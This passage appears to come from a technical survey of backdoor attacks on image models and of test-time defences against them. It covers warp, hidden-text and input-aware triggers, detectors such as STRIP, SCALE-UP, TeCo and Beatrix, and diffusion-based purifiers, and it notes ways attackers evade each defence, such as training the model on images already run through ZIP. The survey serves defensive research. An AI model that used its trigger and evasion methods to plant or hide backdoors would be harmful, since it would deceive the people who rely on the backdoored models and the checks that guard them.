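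STRIP nevertheless did worse against these triggers than against a pasted square or a blended trigger. The triggered images had higher entropies, which made them harder to flag. This comparison ranks the three attacks but doesn't give the share of triggered images STRIP would miss at a chosen false positive rate. The triggers were reusable on faces, so non-reusability can't fully explain the result. STRIP's blending probably masks some of the faint noise, whichever image the noise came from.

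On ImageNet, the largest pixel change that the "invisible" trigger made in each image averaged about 83 on a scale of 255, against 23 for the blended trigger. Li and colleagues argue that their images still look natural, and that the blended pattern is quite obvious on dark backgrounds even though its largest pixel change is smaller.

### WaNet and the fixed warp

The third attack adds nothing to the image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend it slightly instead, as if somebody had printed it on a rubber sheet and tugged at a few points. The attacker draws random shifts for a 4 × 4 grid of points, scales them down and interpolates between them to get a small, smooth shift for every pixel. This set of shifts is the warping field M, and the triggered image is

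B(x) = W(x, M)

where W moves the pixels of x as M prescribes. The attacker chooses M once and uses it for every image.

Ordinary poisoning with warped images produced a working backdoor, but the model learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected it. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which they randomly perturbed the warping field M in a fifth of the training examples and trained the model to give those images their correct labels. The resulting CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%, and it correctly classified 93.55% of images with a different, random warp. Neural Cleanse did not detect this backdoor.

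People found WaNet's warp much harder to spot than earlier triggers. Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people, showed them 50 traffic-sign images for each, half of them triggered, and asked them to judge which were clean. The participants misjudged 28.0% of the images in the WaNet set, and at most 7.7% in the set for any of four older attacks. They mistook 38.6% of the warped images for clean ones, when guessing would give about 50%. They sometimes spotted the warp because a sign was not quite round.

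STRIP also failed on WaNet. Blending a warped image with an unwarped one breaks up the geometric pattern the model has learned, so the entropies looked like those of a clean model, even though the warp works on any image. An attack can therefore evade STRIP without being input-aware, because blending can also destroy a fixed trigger spread over the whole image.

Researchers disagree about which kind of trigger WaNet has. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) classes it as a dynamic attack with image-specific triggers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists it as both "sample-specific" and "static". They disagree because "trigger" can mean either the attacker's instruction, "apply M", which is the same for every image, or the resulting change in pixel values, W(x, M) − x, which depends on where the edges and colours in the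 image are.

Even on the second meaning, WaNet is not strictly input-aware. If two photographs differ only because one is uniformly brighter, the warp changes the pixel values of both by the same amounts, so the diversity ratio is zero. The attacker can also reuse M on any picture. The noise mode doesn't prevent this, because it teaches the model to ignore other warps, whereas the cross-trigger mode teaches a model to ignore a genuine trigger on the wrong image.

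WaNet is best described as applying the same transformation to every input, with pixel changes that depend on the input. It is a hard test for a defence that looks for a patch or a repeated pixel pattern. But a defence that stops both fixed patches and WaNet may still fail against a trigger that works on only one image.

### What the attacker has to pay

To make triggers non-reusable, Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who has complete control over training and then delivers the finished model. WaNet makes the same assumption. Li and colleagues argue that the input-aware attack is much less of a real-world threat because it requires changing the training loss. As published, it threatens people who download a trained model, but not those who train a standard model on images from the internet. The hidden-text attack threatens both groups.

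Surveys can blur the distinction between poisoning data and controlling training. Wu and colleagues place the hidden-text attack under data poisoning, and the input-aware attack and WaNet under control of training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the last two under dataset poisoning, which could give the impression that a few poisoned images are enough to carry them out.

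| Attack | What the attacker must control | How the attacker makes a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches | Some training data | Draw random pixels |
| Hidden text | Some training data | Run the encoder on the image |
| WaNet | The whole training process | Apply the fixed warp |
| Input-aware | The whole training process | Run the generator on the image |

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Training the encoder that hides text in images took 7 hours and 35 minutes on ImageNet, but an attacker can reuse an existing encoder. One trained on faces worked almost as well on ImageNet, with a success rate of 99.4%. Hiding the text then takes 0.2 seconds per image. The input-aware generator takes under 3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker has to train it together with the classifier it will fool.

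The later *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes a trigger generator that takes both an image and a label, so the attacker can pick a different wrong answer for each attack. The generator must still be trained jointly with the classifier.

*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker publishes only a network design, which an automated search has selected because trigger generators can easily learn to fool it. The victim then trains the network on clean data. On CIFAR-10, input-aware triggers worked 81.51% of the time on this design, but they also worked 59.73% of the time on ResNet18, a standard design that nobody had tampered with. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from the trained generator, which can fool ordinary models as adversarial examples do. The chosen design adds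 about 22 percentage points.

When the input comes from a camera, an attacker can use a physical object as the trigger, such as sunglasses or a sticker on a sign. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tests seven everyday objects as triggers. An input-aware trigger is harder to use with a camera because it has to match an image that doesn't exist until the camera takes it. Nguyen and Tran tested theirs on digital images. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023) names two general obstacles to moving digital attacks into the physical world: visual distortion weakens the triggers, and many have no real-world counterpart. It addresses these by using recognisable objects as triggers.

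Physical triggers also have drawbacks. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on attacking traffic-sign recognition, points out that a sticker affects every passing system and that somebody has to go back and remove it.

WaNet came closest to a physical test. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean images correctly, and the attack worked on 96% of the warped ones. The warp survived being photographed, but Nguyen and Tran had applied it to the digital files beforehand. On a real road, an attacker would have to warp the background as well as the sign. Such attacks are much easier where people submit image files directly, as with an online classification service.

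## Statistical tests meant to catch both kinds of trigger, 2022–2025

STRIP failed on input-aware triggers because it blends in a second picture. Those triggers survived smoothing and colour reduction better than clean labels did, so a defender can instead damage an image without mixing in another.

STRIP assumes that a trigger works on any image. Most of the tests in this section make a weaker assumption, that degrading an image affects a label caused by a trigger differently from a label based on the picture itself. The tests are based on different assumptions about what this difference looks like, so they also make different errors.

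### Brightening the image

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, started from the earlier finding that brightening a pasted square does not weaken the attack, though dimming it does. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can brighten everything. SCALE-UP takes pixel values on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), multiplies them all by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, and cuts off anything above 1. The score is the share of these copies that keep the original label. For a classifier C and a set S of multipliers, it is

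SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σₙ 1{C(n · x) = C(x)}

where the sum runs over the multipliers n in S, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency.

Multiplying pixel values by 11 pushes every value above about 0.09 to the maximum, so little of a photograph survives except its darkest parts. Guo and colleagues found that as they brightened images, a backdoored model's confidence in the original label fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. An image that keeps its label as it is brightened is therefore suspicious. Images with input-aware triggers could in principle also keep their labels, since brightening leaves each trigger on the image it was made for.

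Guo and colleagues support the test with a theorem, but its assumptions differ from the conditions in their experiments. The theorem replaces the neural network with kernel regression, a simpler method that labels an input by its similarity to the training examples. It holds only as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones, whereas the tested attacks poisoned 5–10% of the data. It also covers only one fixed pattern added by the mask formula, not warps or input-aware triggers. The main evidence is experimental, and the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

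| Attack | SCALE-UP, no clean data | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| Pasted square, trained to survive movement | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.947 | 0.941 |
| Clean-label, pattern over the whole image | 0.816 | 0.671 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.475 |
| Hidden text | 0.945 | 0.498 |

SCALE-UP needs only labels, while STRIP needs class probabilities. SCALE-UP also detected a source-specific trigger, the kind that had defeated STRIP, with an AUROC of 0.971 against STRIP's 0.617. But its performance depends on the network, and its AUROC for hidden text fell to 0.767 with VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

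Hidden text is the closest attack in this table to a strict input-aware attack, but a trigger made for one image can also work on another. Guo and colleagues did not test Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, so their results do not show whether SCALE-UP catches strictly input-aware triggers.

The test wrongly flags clean images that keep their label when brightened. With five brightened copies, the score can take only six values, and the strictest possible rule flags only images that keep their label in all five. The false positive rate can't fall below the share of clean images that do so, and in some classes many do. A defender with clean images can partly correct for this by comparing each score with the usual score for the predicted class. With 100 clean images per class, this raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933.

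The test sometimes fails altogether on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB. Guo and colleagues suspect that models fit the clean images in these datasets so closely that brightening them doesn't change the predicted labels either.

SCALE-UP also tends to miss triggers that the model has learned only weakly. When Guo and colleagues poisoned just 0.4% of the training data, the attack worked on fewer than 70% of triggered images. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 when they counted only the images where the attack worked, and above 0.8 when they counted all triggered images. This weakness is less serious because a triggered image that still gets the right label does no harm.

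### Comparing fifteen kinds of damage

TeCo, the label-only detector by Liu and colleagues, relies on the assumption that a trigger withstands some types of image corruption but not others, not that it is tougher than the picture around it. The defender applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression, each at severities from 1 to 5. For each type, TeCo records the lowest severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of the recorded severities.

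With five types of corruption instead of 15, a clean photograph of a ship might lose its label at severities 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3. The mean is 3.2, the squared differences from it average 0.16, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.4. A triggered photograph might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, because noise and blur destroy the trigger at low severities and the other corruptions never destroy it. The mean is 4.2, the squared differences average 4.96, and the standard deviation is about 2.2. With a threshold of 1, TeCo would flag only the triggered photograph.

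Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in models with five different backdoors. As the corruptions became more severe, clean accuracy fell at a similar rate under most of them, while the attack success rate fell sharply under some and hardly changed under others. They suspect that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut alongside its ordinary task. They add in their supplement that some corruptions affect texture and others structure, so a trigger can survive one group and not the other.

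Their tests include the strict input-aware attack. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network (PreActResNet18) and a small vision transformer (MobileViT).

| Attack | TeCo, convolutional | TeCo, transformer | STRIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 0.911 | 0.682 | 0.790 |
| Blended pattern | 0.935 | 0.927 | 0.726 |
| Input-aware | 0.905 | 0.811 | 0.283 |
| WaNet | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.395 |
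| Hidden text | 0.868 | 0.920 | 0.364 |

On the convolutional network, TeCo did about as well on input-aware triggers as on a pasted square. Its worst result here was on the transformer with the pasted square, which is the oldest and simplest trigger. TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 across all datasets, networks and attacks.

STRIP's score of 0.283 is well below chance, so images with input-aware triggers looked less suspicious to it than clean ones. Yet STRIP reached 0.944 against the same attack on a larger transformer trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and repeat runs gave nearly the same figure, so these triggers evidently don't evade blending on every model. STRIP's results for the pasted square on CIFAR-10 also differ between the two papers, at 0.989 in Guo and colleagues' tests and 0.790 here, so the papers' figures don't show whether SCALE-UP or TeCo is better.

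Liu and colleagues also ran a detector that never queries the suspect model. It is a separate network trained on clean and artificially altered images to spot unnatural traces in an image's frequencies. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUROC of 1.000 for the input-aware attack and 0.566 for WaNet. The input-aware triggers that defeat STRIP are therefore easy to detect from the image alone, at least for a defender with plenty of clean images to train on. A defence that catches these triggers may still miss subtler input-aware ones.

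The false alarm rates are less encouraging than the AUROCs. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 model, TeCo caught about 95% of input-aware triggers and wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 attacks, it would catch about 95 attacks and raise almost 100,000 false alarms. Liu and colleagues also used the triggered images to choose the threshold for this result, which a real defender could not do.

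TeCo can work without clean data, as its designers say, but it is less accurate that way. A defender with no data has to guess the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 0.79 on test sets where roughly half the images carried triggers. The averages ranged from 0.65 for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet to 0.92 for the same type on GTSRB. Using a single clean image to set the threshold raised the overall average to 0.90 for convolutional networks and 0.86 for transformers.

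TeCo would miss a trigger that survived all 15 corruptions, or one that failed at the lowest severity every time, because its formula would give both a standard deviation of 0. It might flag a clean image that the model recognises mainly by fine texture, since the image could lose its label under slight blur but keep it under fog. All-to-all attacks are also harder for TeCo to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.775 on GTSRB.

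Checking one image can take 75 extra queries, though TeCo stops increasing a corruption's severity once the label changes. TeCo seems to need a variety of corruptions. Its average AUROC was 0.780 with only the three types of noise and 0.536 with only the four digital corruptions, such as pixelation and JPEG compression.

### Swapping patches and adding noise

*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) combines five measures. The defender needs only the model's output labels and 30 clean images. Each measure is the share of 30 trials, one per clean image, that produce a certain outcome.

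| Measure | What the defender does | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Pastes the centre of the suspect image onto a clean image | The clean image takes the suspect's label |
| Weakness | The same | The clean image keeps its own label |
| Sensitivity | Pastes the centre of a clean image onto the suspect | The suspect keeps its label |
| Inverse sensitivity | The same | The suspect takes the clean image's label |
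| Noise invariance | Adds random noise to the suspect | The suspect keeps its label |

Robustness, for example, is

r = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(z) = f(paste(U, xᵢ))}

where z is the suspect image, U is its central part and x₁ to xₙ are the clean images. This is much like SentiNet's pasting test, but without the heatmap and the white-box access it required.

Robustness and weakness are not exact opposites, because a pasted image can get a third label that is neither the suspect's nor the clean image's own. In an all-to-all attack on digits, for example, a triggered 7 is classified as an 8, and the same trigger pasted onto a clean 3 makes it a 4. Robustness would then suggest that the patch is harmless, while weakness would show that it has changed the label. The full test had an AUROC of 0.938 on this attack, compared with 0.457 for STRIP.

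The defender repeats the pasting with 16 patch sizes, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and the noise with 16 strengths, so each measure is a list of 16 numbers. For each measure, an outlier detector learns from the clean images what a normal list looks like, and a sixth detector combines the five results. The defender doesn't have to know in advance whether a trigger makes labels more stable or less.

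As Fu and colleagues added more noise to traffic signs, clean signs kept their labels less and less often. Signs with WaNet's warp also kept their labels less often at first, but did so more often again under strong noise.

This may explain an apparent conflict with SCALE-UP. Guo and colleagues' test treated only unusual stability as suspicious, and its AUROC for WaNet on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0.497 when they replaced brightening with increasing noise. Fu and colleagues, who also treat unusual instability as suspicious, reached 0.924 on the same dataset. Without the noise measure, their result was 0.508, so the four pasting measures alone did little better than chance there.

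The AUROC was at least 0.924 in all 15 test cases, which include a white square on traffic signs (0.969), real-world sunglasses patterns on faces (0.986) and hidden text on ImageNet (0.984). The strict input-aware attack is not among them. It would probably make two of the measures useless, because an input-aware trigger should do nothing when the defender pastes it onto a clean image. Detection would then depend on the noise and on the effect of pasting clean patches onto the suspect image.

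The clean images also affect which inputs the test misclassifies, since it may flag anything unlike them as an attack. Thirty images can't include an example from each of the 200 ImageNet classes tested. Fu and colleagues used 100 more clean images to choose a threshold, which gave a false positive rate of 2.53% for hidden text and 11.2% for WaNet on CIFAR-10. They also ran the detector on an MNIST model that had no backdoor, a check most papers leave out, and found that it lowered accuracy from 98.95% to 95.86%.

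Fu and colleagues expect the hardest trigger to be one that spreads across the image and resists noise about as well as ordinary features do. WaNet on CIFAR-10 came closest to this. The test also needs far more queries than the other tests. Each kind of pasted image serves two measures, so each patch or noise setting requires 90 altered images, and the 16 settings together require 1,440 queries per input.

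### What white-box access adds

A black-box test has to infer how the model reached its answer from the way the answer changes. A defender with white-box access can look at the model's intermediate activations. If a trigger makes the model label a cat as an airplane, the label is the same as for a real airplane, but the activations that led to it may differ.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, look for this difference in the way activations occur together. A layer of an image classifier has many channels, each of which responds to some feature at different places in the picture. If v is a table of these responses with one row per channel, its Gram matrix is

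G = v vᵀ

and the entry for channels i and j is large when both respond strongly in the same places. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ (vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

which raise each response to the power p and so give more weight to the strongest ones. The defender uses orders 1 to 4.

The defender needs about 30 clean images per class. Beatrix uses them to calculate the median of each matrix entry and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median). It treats values within ten such deviations of the median as normal. To score a new input, it measures how far each entry lies outside the normal range for the predicted class, as a fraction of the nearest limit, and averages over all entries, counting those inside the range as 0.

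Ma and colleagues report F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. Half of the 4,000 test images for each dataset carried triggers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, input-aware | GTSRB, fixed | GTSRB, input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.7% | 28.3% | 91.9% | 29.7% |
| SentiNet | 93.5% | 0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Beatrix | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

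SentiNet and Beatrix both have white-box access, but that access alone is not enough to catch both kinds of trigger. SentiNet pastes the suspected trigger onto other images, so it can detect only triggers that still work there. Beatrix never moves the trigger, so it does not have this limitation.

Comparing TeCo with Beatrix gives a rough idea of how much access to activations helps. For input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, TeCo's F1 score was 92.1% even at its best threshold, about five points below Beatrix's. Beatrix is also much faster than STRIP, because it only reads activations that the model computes anyway. Ma and colleagues measured about 0.000035 seconds per image for Beatrix and 0.04 seconds for STRIP.

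False alarms remain a problem on CIFAR-10. Beatrix caught 99.0% of the input-aware triggers there, and 95.4% of its alarms were correct. On a test set that is half triggered, this means a false positive rate of about 4.8%, compared with about 0.2% on GTSRB.

Ma and colleagues treat a triggered image as an outlier, an input unlike the data the model learned from. But clean images can be outliers too. An airplane photographed from an odd angle might produce activations unlike those of the 30 reference images. The right threshold also varies widely between datasets. Liu and colleagues put it at about 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for GTSRB, so a defender can't simply reuse one dataset's threshold on another.

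Beatrix did less well on text. In one attack on a toxic-comment classifier, a language model writes a different trigger sentence for each comment. Beatrix caught 75.2% of the comments with these triggers at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Object detectors and image generators

An object detector gives each object it finds in a picture a box, a class and a confidence score. A backdoor can make it report a person who isn't there, miss one who is, or put an object in the wrong class. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a backdoor detector with one test for objects that appear and another for objects that vanish.

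To detect triggers that make false objects appear, TRACE blends the picture faintly with about 30 backgrounds and measures how much the confidence in each object varies. Models recognise ordinary objects partly by their surroundings, so a car on a road should score higher than a car in the sky. A trigger that the model mistakes for a person scores about the same on every background, so TRACE treats low variance as suspicious.

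A vanished object has no confidence score to measure. TRACE instead pastes a small stop sign at many positions in the picture. Confidence in the sign drops sharply near a trigger that hides objects, and the hidden objects can reappear when the sign covers the trigger. High variance is suspicious in this test. The combined score is

σ(variance across positions) − σ(variance across backgrounds)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) puts both values on the same scale.

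TRACE needs the detector's boxes and confidence scores and some publicly available pictures, but not the detector's weights or training data. Its average AUROC over seven attacks ranged from 0.818 to 0.914, depending on the dataset and the type of object detector. SCALE-UP and TeCo were close to chance on the same task, averaging 0.469 and 0.578 with the YOLO detector and MS-COCO photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both methods altering all pixels alike, without separating objects from background. TRACE's weakest result with the same detector and photographs was 0.817, for a backdoor activated when two ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, appear together.

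The background test wrongly flags stop signs as triggers. Their shape and colour are so uniform that a model recognises them confidently anywhere, as it does a trigger. This uniformity also makes a stop sign a good probe for the second test. To reduce false alarms, TRACE compares each suspicious object with a reference picture of its class and ignores those that are similar enough. The defender needs a reference for every class, and a trigger that resembled one might go undetected.

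*UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, tests image generators by comparing whole pictures instead of labels. It covers diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image, often guided by a text prompt. A trigger in the noise or the prompt makes a backdoored model produce an image, or a type of image, that the attacker chose. UFID generates pictures from several altered versions of the input, made by adding a little more noise to a noise input or appending unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man", to a prompt. It then uses a standard image encoder to convert the pictures into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Clean inputs should produce varied pictures, while triggered inputs should produce much the same picture each time.

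The defender sees only the inputs and the generated images. Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC of nearly 1 for models without prompts and 0.90 for models with them. They also prove that clean outputs vary more than triggered ones after the change, but the experiments are stronger evidence because the proof assumes that clean outputs vary more by a certain margin.

UFID could wrongly flag a clean prompt if it is so specific that the pictures look alike whatever phrase follows it. It could also miss a backdoor that produces varied outputs, such as many different pictures of cats. Guan and colleagues add further information to the test to deal with such attacks.

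With prompts, UFID relies on nearly the same assumption as the original STRIP, that the trigger keeps working when the defender changes the rest of the input. TRACE's background test relies on a similar assumption. An attacker who could tie a trigger to one exact prompt would evade UFID as input-aware triggers evade STRIP, because the phrase UFID adds would switch the backdoor off and the images would vary as they do for a clean prompt.

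## Repairing the whole image before classification, 2023–2026

When a detector flags an image, the user gets no classification for it. This is a problem for a clinic that sends scans to an online service and wants a result for every scan. A purifier alters every image and passes it to the model, so it needs no threshold for deciding which images look suspicious.

Choosing how much to alter an image is hard because a stronger change destroys more triggers but also more of the picture. ShrinkPad, for example, stopped ordinary attacks but noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images. From 2023, researchers tried to avoid this trade-off by damaging each image and then rebuilding it with a generative model. The model is trained on ordinary pictures, which probably don't contain the attacker's trigger, so it should restore objects such as cars and faces without restoring the trigger.

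Most of these purifiers never query the suspect model, so they need even less access than a label-only detector. The same purifier can clean inputs for a classifier or an image-captioning model.

### Blurring and rebuilding

Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, introduced ZIP, which blurs an image and restores it with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. If x₀ is a clean image and ε is random noise, the noisy image after t steps is

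xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in xₜ. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

Without guidance, this process would produce a plausible picture, but not the user's. Defenders could instead add noise to the user's image and then remove the noise, but *Mask and Restore* (2023) reports that DiffPure, a method of this kind, was very slow and often left the trigger working.

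ZIP guides the process with the blurred image. Let A be the blur, which replaces each block of pixels with its average, and let A† copy that average back to every pixel in the block. Any image x then splits into two parts:

x = A†A x + (I − A†A) x

The first part holds the block averages, and the second holds the fine detail that the blur removes. Here I is the identity, which leaves an image unchanged. At each step, ZIP takes the averages from the suspect image, adds noise to them to match that step, and takes the detail from the diffusion model.

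For example, four pixels with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 have an average of 25. If a trigger adds 20 to two of them and subtracts 20 from the other two, the average stays at 25, so the blur removes the trigger and the diffusion model draws new detail. If the trigger adds 20 to all four pixels, the average rises to 45 and the trigger stays in the image.

Shi and colleagues' own analysis implies the same. If p is the trigger, the purified image equals the clean image plus A†A p, the blurred trigger, plus some error in the fine detail. They argue that the leftover trigger is usually negligible, because most triggers are faint or consist of fine patterns. ZIP also relies less on the suspect image's averages in the last steps, so the diffusion model may smooth away what is left. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP against its own attack on models that handle both images and text. ZIP weakened the attack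 on the captioning model LLaVA, but the purified images kept much of what activates the backdoor, particularly when the trigger was a patch.

Shi and colleagues tested ZIP against a pasted square, a version of the square trained to survive movement, and a blended pattern. The average attack success rate fell from 99.56% to 5.87% on CIFAR-10, from 99.96% to 7.10% on GTSRB, and from 89.11% to 8.94% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy fell by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on GTSRB and 3.0 on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 images with the blended pattern, ZIP cut the attack success rate to 7.75%, but the model classified only 57.98% of these images correctly.

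The trade-off also remains in the results for the blended pattern on Imagenette. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 86.14% and the attack worked 99.85% of the time.

| Damage before restoration | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 2 × 2 blocks | 84.05% | 26.11% | 63.46% |
| Blur, 4 × 4 blocks | 81.42% | 8.35% | 78.36% |
| Blur, 8 × 8 blocks | 71.03% | 7.69% | 67.13% |
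| Conversion to grey | 79.79% | 99.40% | 10.59% |

The best block size depends on the attack. For Imagenette, the main results use 2 × 2 blocks against the pasted square and 4 × 4 blocks against the other two triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the attack could not make that choice. This matters little here, since using 4 × 4 blocks on the model with the pasted square would have lowered clean accuracy by only another 1.3 points.

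An attacker who knows about ZIP can do much better. Shi and colleagues let the attacker run triggered images through ZIP, with both blurring and conversion to grey, and train the model on the results. At test time the attacker used the original pasted square. The square worked on 24.00% of images without any defence and on 79.89% after ZIP, because ZIP turned a weak trigger into one the model had learned. Shi and colleagues recommend switching to a transformation that the attacker didn't expect, but not every switch helps much. Blurring alone lowered the success rate to 18.47%, while conversion to grey alone left it at 73.52%.

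### Fitting the damage to the trigger

ZIP damages every part of an image equally. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, looked for a way to use strong damage only where it is needed. They measured how visible ten attacks' triggers were on CIFAR-10 and how much random noise each could survive. Their measure of visibility is

v = (1 − SSIM) / 2

where SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the clean and triggered images region by region and equals 1 if they are identical. Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 stopped working before the weight of the noise in the image reached 0.18. The triggers that survived more noise than this were all highly visible, which should make them easier to find.

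SampDetox uses this pattern in two stages:

1. Add light noise to the whole image, equal to 20 diffusion steps, and remove it with a diffusion model.
2. Compare the result with the original pixel by pixel. Add noise again, up to 120 steps' worth where the two differ most, and remove it.

The comparison can reveal a visible trigger because the diffusion model restores ordinary content more faithfully than a pattern missing from its training data. Yang and colleagues also prove that adding noise makes triggered and clean images steadily harder to tell apart. The theorem doesn't show that 20 or 120 steps are enough, and unlimited noise would erase the picture along with the trigger.

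*BDFirewall* takes issue with the visibility score. A pasted square gets a low score, 0.052 on average in Yang and colleagues' tests, because it covers only a small part of the image, yet it completely replaces the pixels underneath. *BDFirewall* therefore sorts triggers by what they do to the area they cover, and removes them in this order:

1. **Patches.** One network marks the clean parts of the image, and a second repaints the rest.
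2. **Overlays across the whole image.** A network estimates the overlay, and the defender subtracts it.
3. **Nearly invisible changes.** The defender adds light noise and removes it with 20 diffusion steps.

The networks for the first two stages learn from artificial triggers that the defender adds to clean images. For patches, the defender randomly varies the shape, position and pattern. For overlays, the network learns to treat the photograph as noise and recover the pattern blended into it, or to return a blank image if there is no pattern. The noise stage comes last because noise softens the sharp edges that reveal a patch. When the noise came first, the attack success rate for a pasted square rose from 2.38% to at least 24.95%.

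Both purifiers were tested against the strict input-aware attack and fixed triggers. These are their designers' results on CIFAR-10 after purification, with the same type of network. Before purification, the attacks succeeded between 89% and 100% of the time.

| Attack | SampDetox: attack success | SampDetox: correct answers | BDFirewall: attack success | BDFirewall: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
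| Pasted square | 2.11% | 90.15% | 2.38% | 84.73% |
| Blended pattern | 1.96% | 86.65% | 4.01% | 74.69% |
| Sine wave over the image | 11.03% | 65.06% | 1.95% | 74.71% |
| WaNet | 5.59% | 88.92% | 2.77% | 84.44% |
| Hidden text | 1.60% | 86.51% | 0.93% | 90.72% |
| Input-aware | 1.45% | 88.62% | 3.47% | 82.83% |

The columns for correct answers are not quite comparable. In Yang and colleagues' tests, about 10% of triggered images got the right label even without a defence, presumably because a tenth of the images already belonged to the target class. *BDFirewall* seems to leave these images out.

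Even so, each purifier handled both kinds of trigger without querying the model, though clean accuracy fell by two to four points on the input-aware model. Input-aware triggers defeated STRIP because they don't work on other images, but purification doesn't depend on whether they do. A trigger can still get past a purifier if it works after the image is altered, and Nguyen and Tran's triggers had still worked after smoothing.

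The two papers report very different results for removing these triggers with light noise and denoising. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method alone cut the success rate of the input-aware attack from 98.19% to 3.82%. In *BDFirewall*, the last stage is similar and also uses 20 steps, but it left the success rate at 93.16% when used alone. For a pasted square, the success rates after treatment were 6.61% and 95.03%, respectively. Differences in the triggers, the trained classifiers or the diffusion models could be responsible. Light noise that stops a trigger from working on one backdoored model may not stop it on another.

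*BDFirewall*'s patch stage alone lowered the success rate of Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack to 5.24%, while the other two stages together left it at 63.43%. The purifier thus succeeds because the attack's triggers look unnatural, which also let a detector find them from the image's frequencies alone. An attacker who made the triggers blend in better could get past the patch stage, and the defence would then depend on the overlay and noise stages.

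*BDFirewall* also needs a small clean dataset that resembles the images the model will receive. When CIFAR-100 was substituted for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by a further 5.31 points on average and the attack success rate rose by 1.14 points. The success rate rose most for the sine wave, from 1.95% to 8.41%, because the overlay stage must learn what ordinary pictures look like before it can separate a pattern from them.

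### Resizing the image and removing frequencies

Restoring an image with diffusion takes a lot of computation. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten simpler ways of altering an image and reversing the change, including rotation, JPEG compression and added noise. They tested them using five attacks and 100 CIFAR-10 images. Shrinking the image and enlarging it again lowered the attack success rate most, and blurring then sharpening it came second.

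Lite-BD shrinks each image by a random factor, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which is trained to add realistic detail to small pictures. The suspect model then labels the new image. If this label differs from the original one, Lite-BD takes this as a sign that it has broken a trigger and keeps the new image. Otherwise, it goes on to a second stage.

The second stage handles triggers that survive resizing. A Fourier transform describes the image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies for gradual changes in brightness to high frequencies for fine texture. Lite-BD divides these frequencies into bands, removes one band at a time and queries the model with each resulting image. If removing a band changes the label, Lite-BD treats that band as containing the trigger and uses the filtered image. If several bands have this effect, it uses the image with the highest one removed,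 since removing fine texture does less harm to the content. If no band changes the label, it returns the original image.

This leaves many clean images untouched, but it treats any change of label as a sign of a trigger. If resizing makes the model misclassify a clean image of a cat as a dog, Lite-BD keeps the label "dog". It also returns the image unaltered, with the trigger still in it, when the trigger survives every change.

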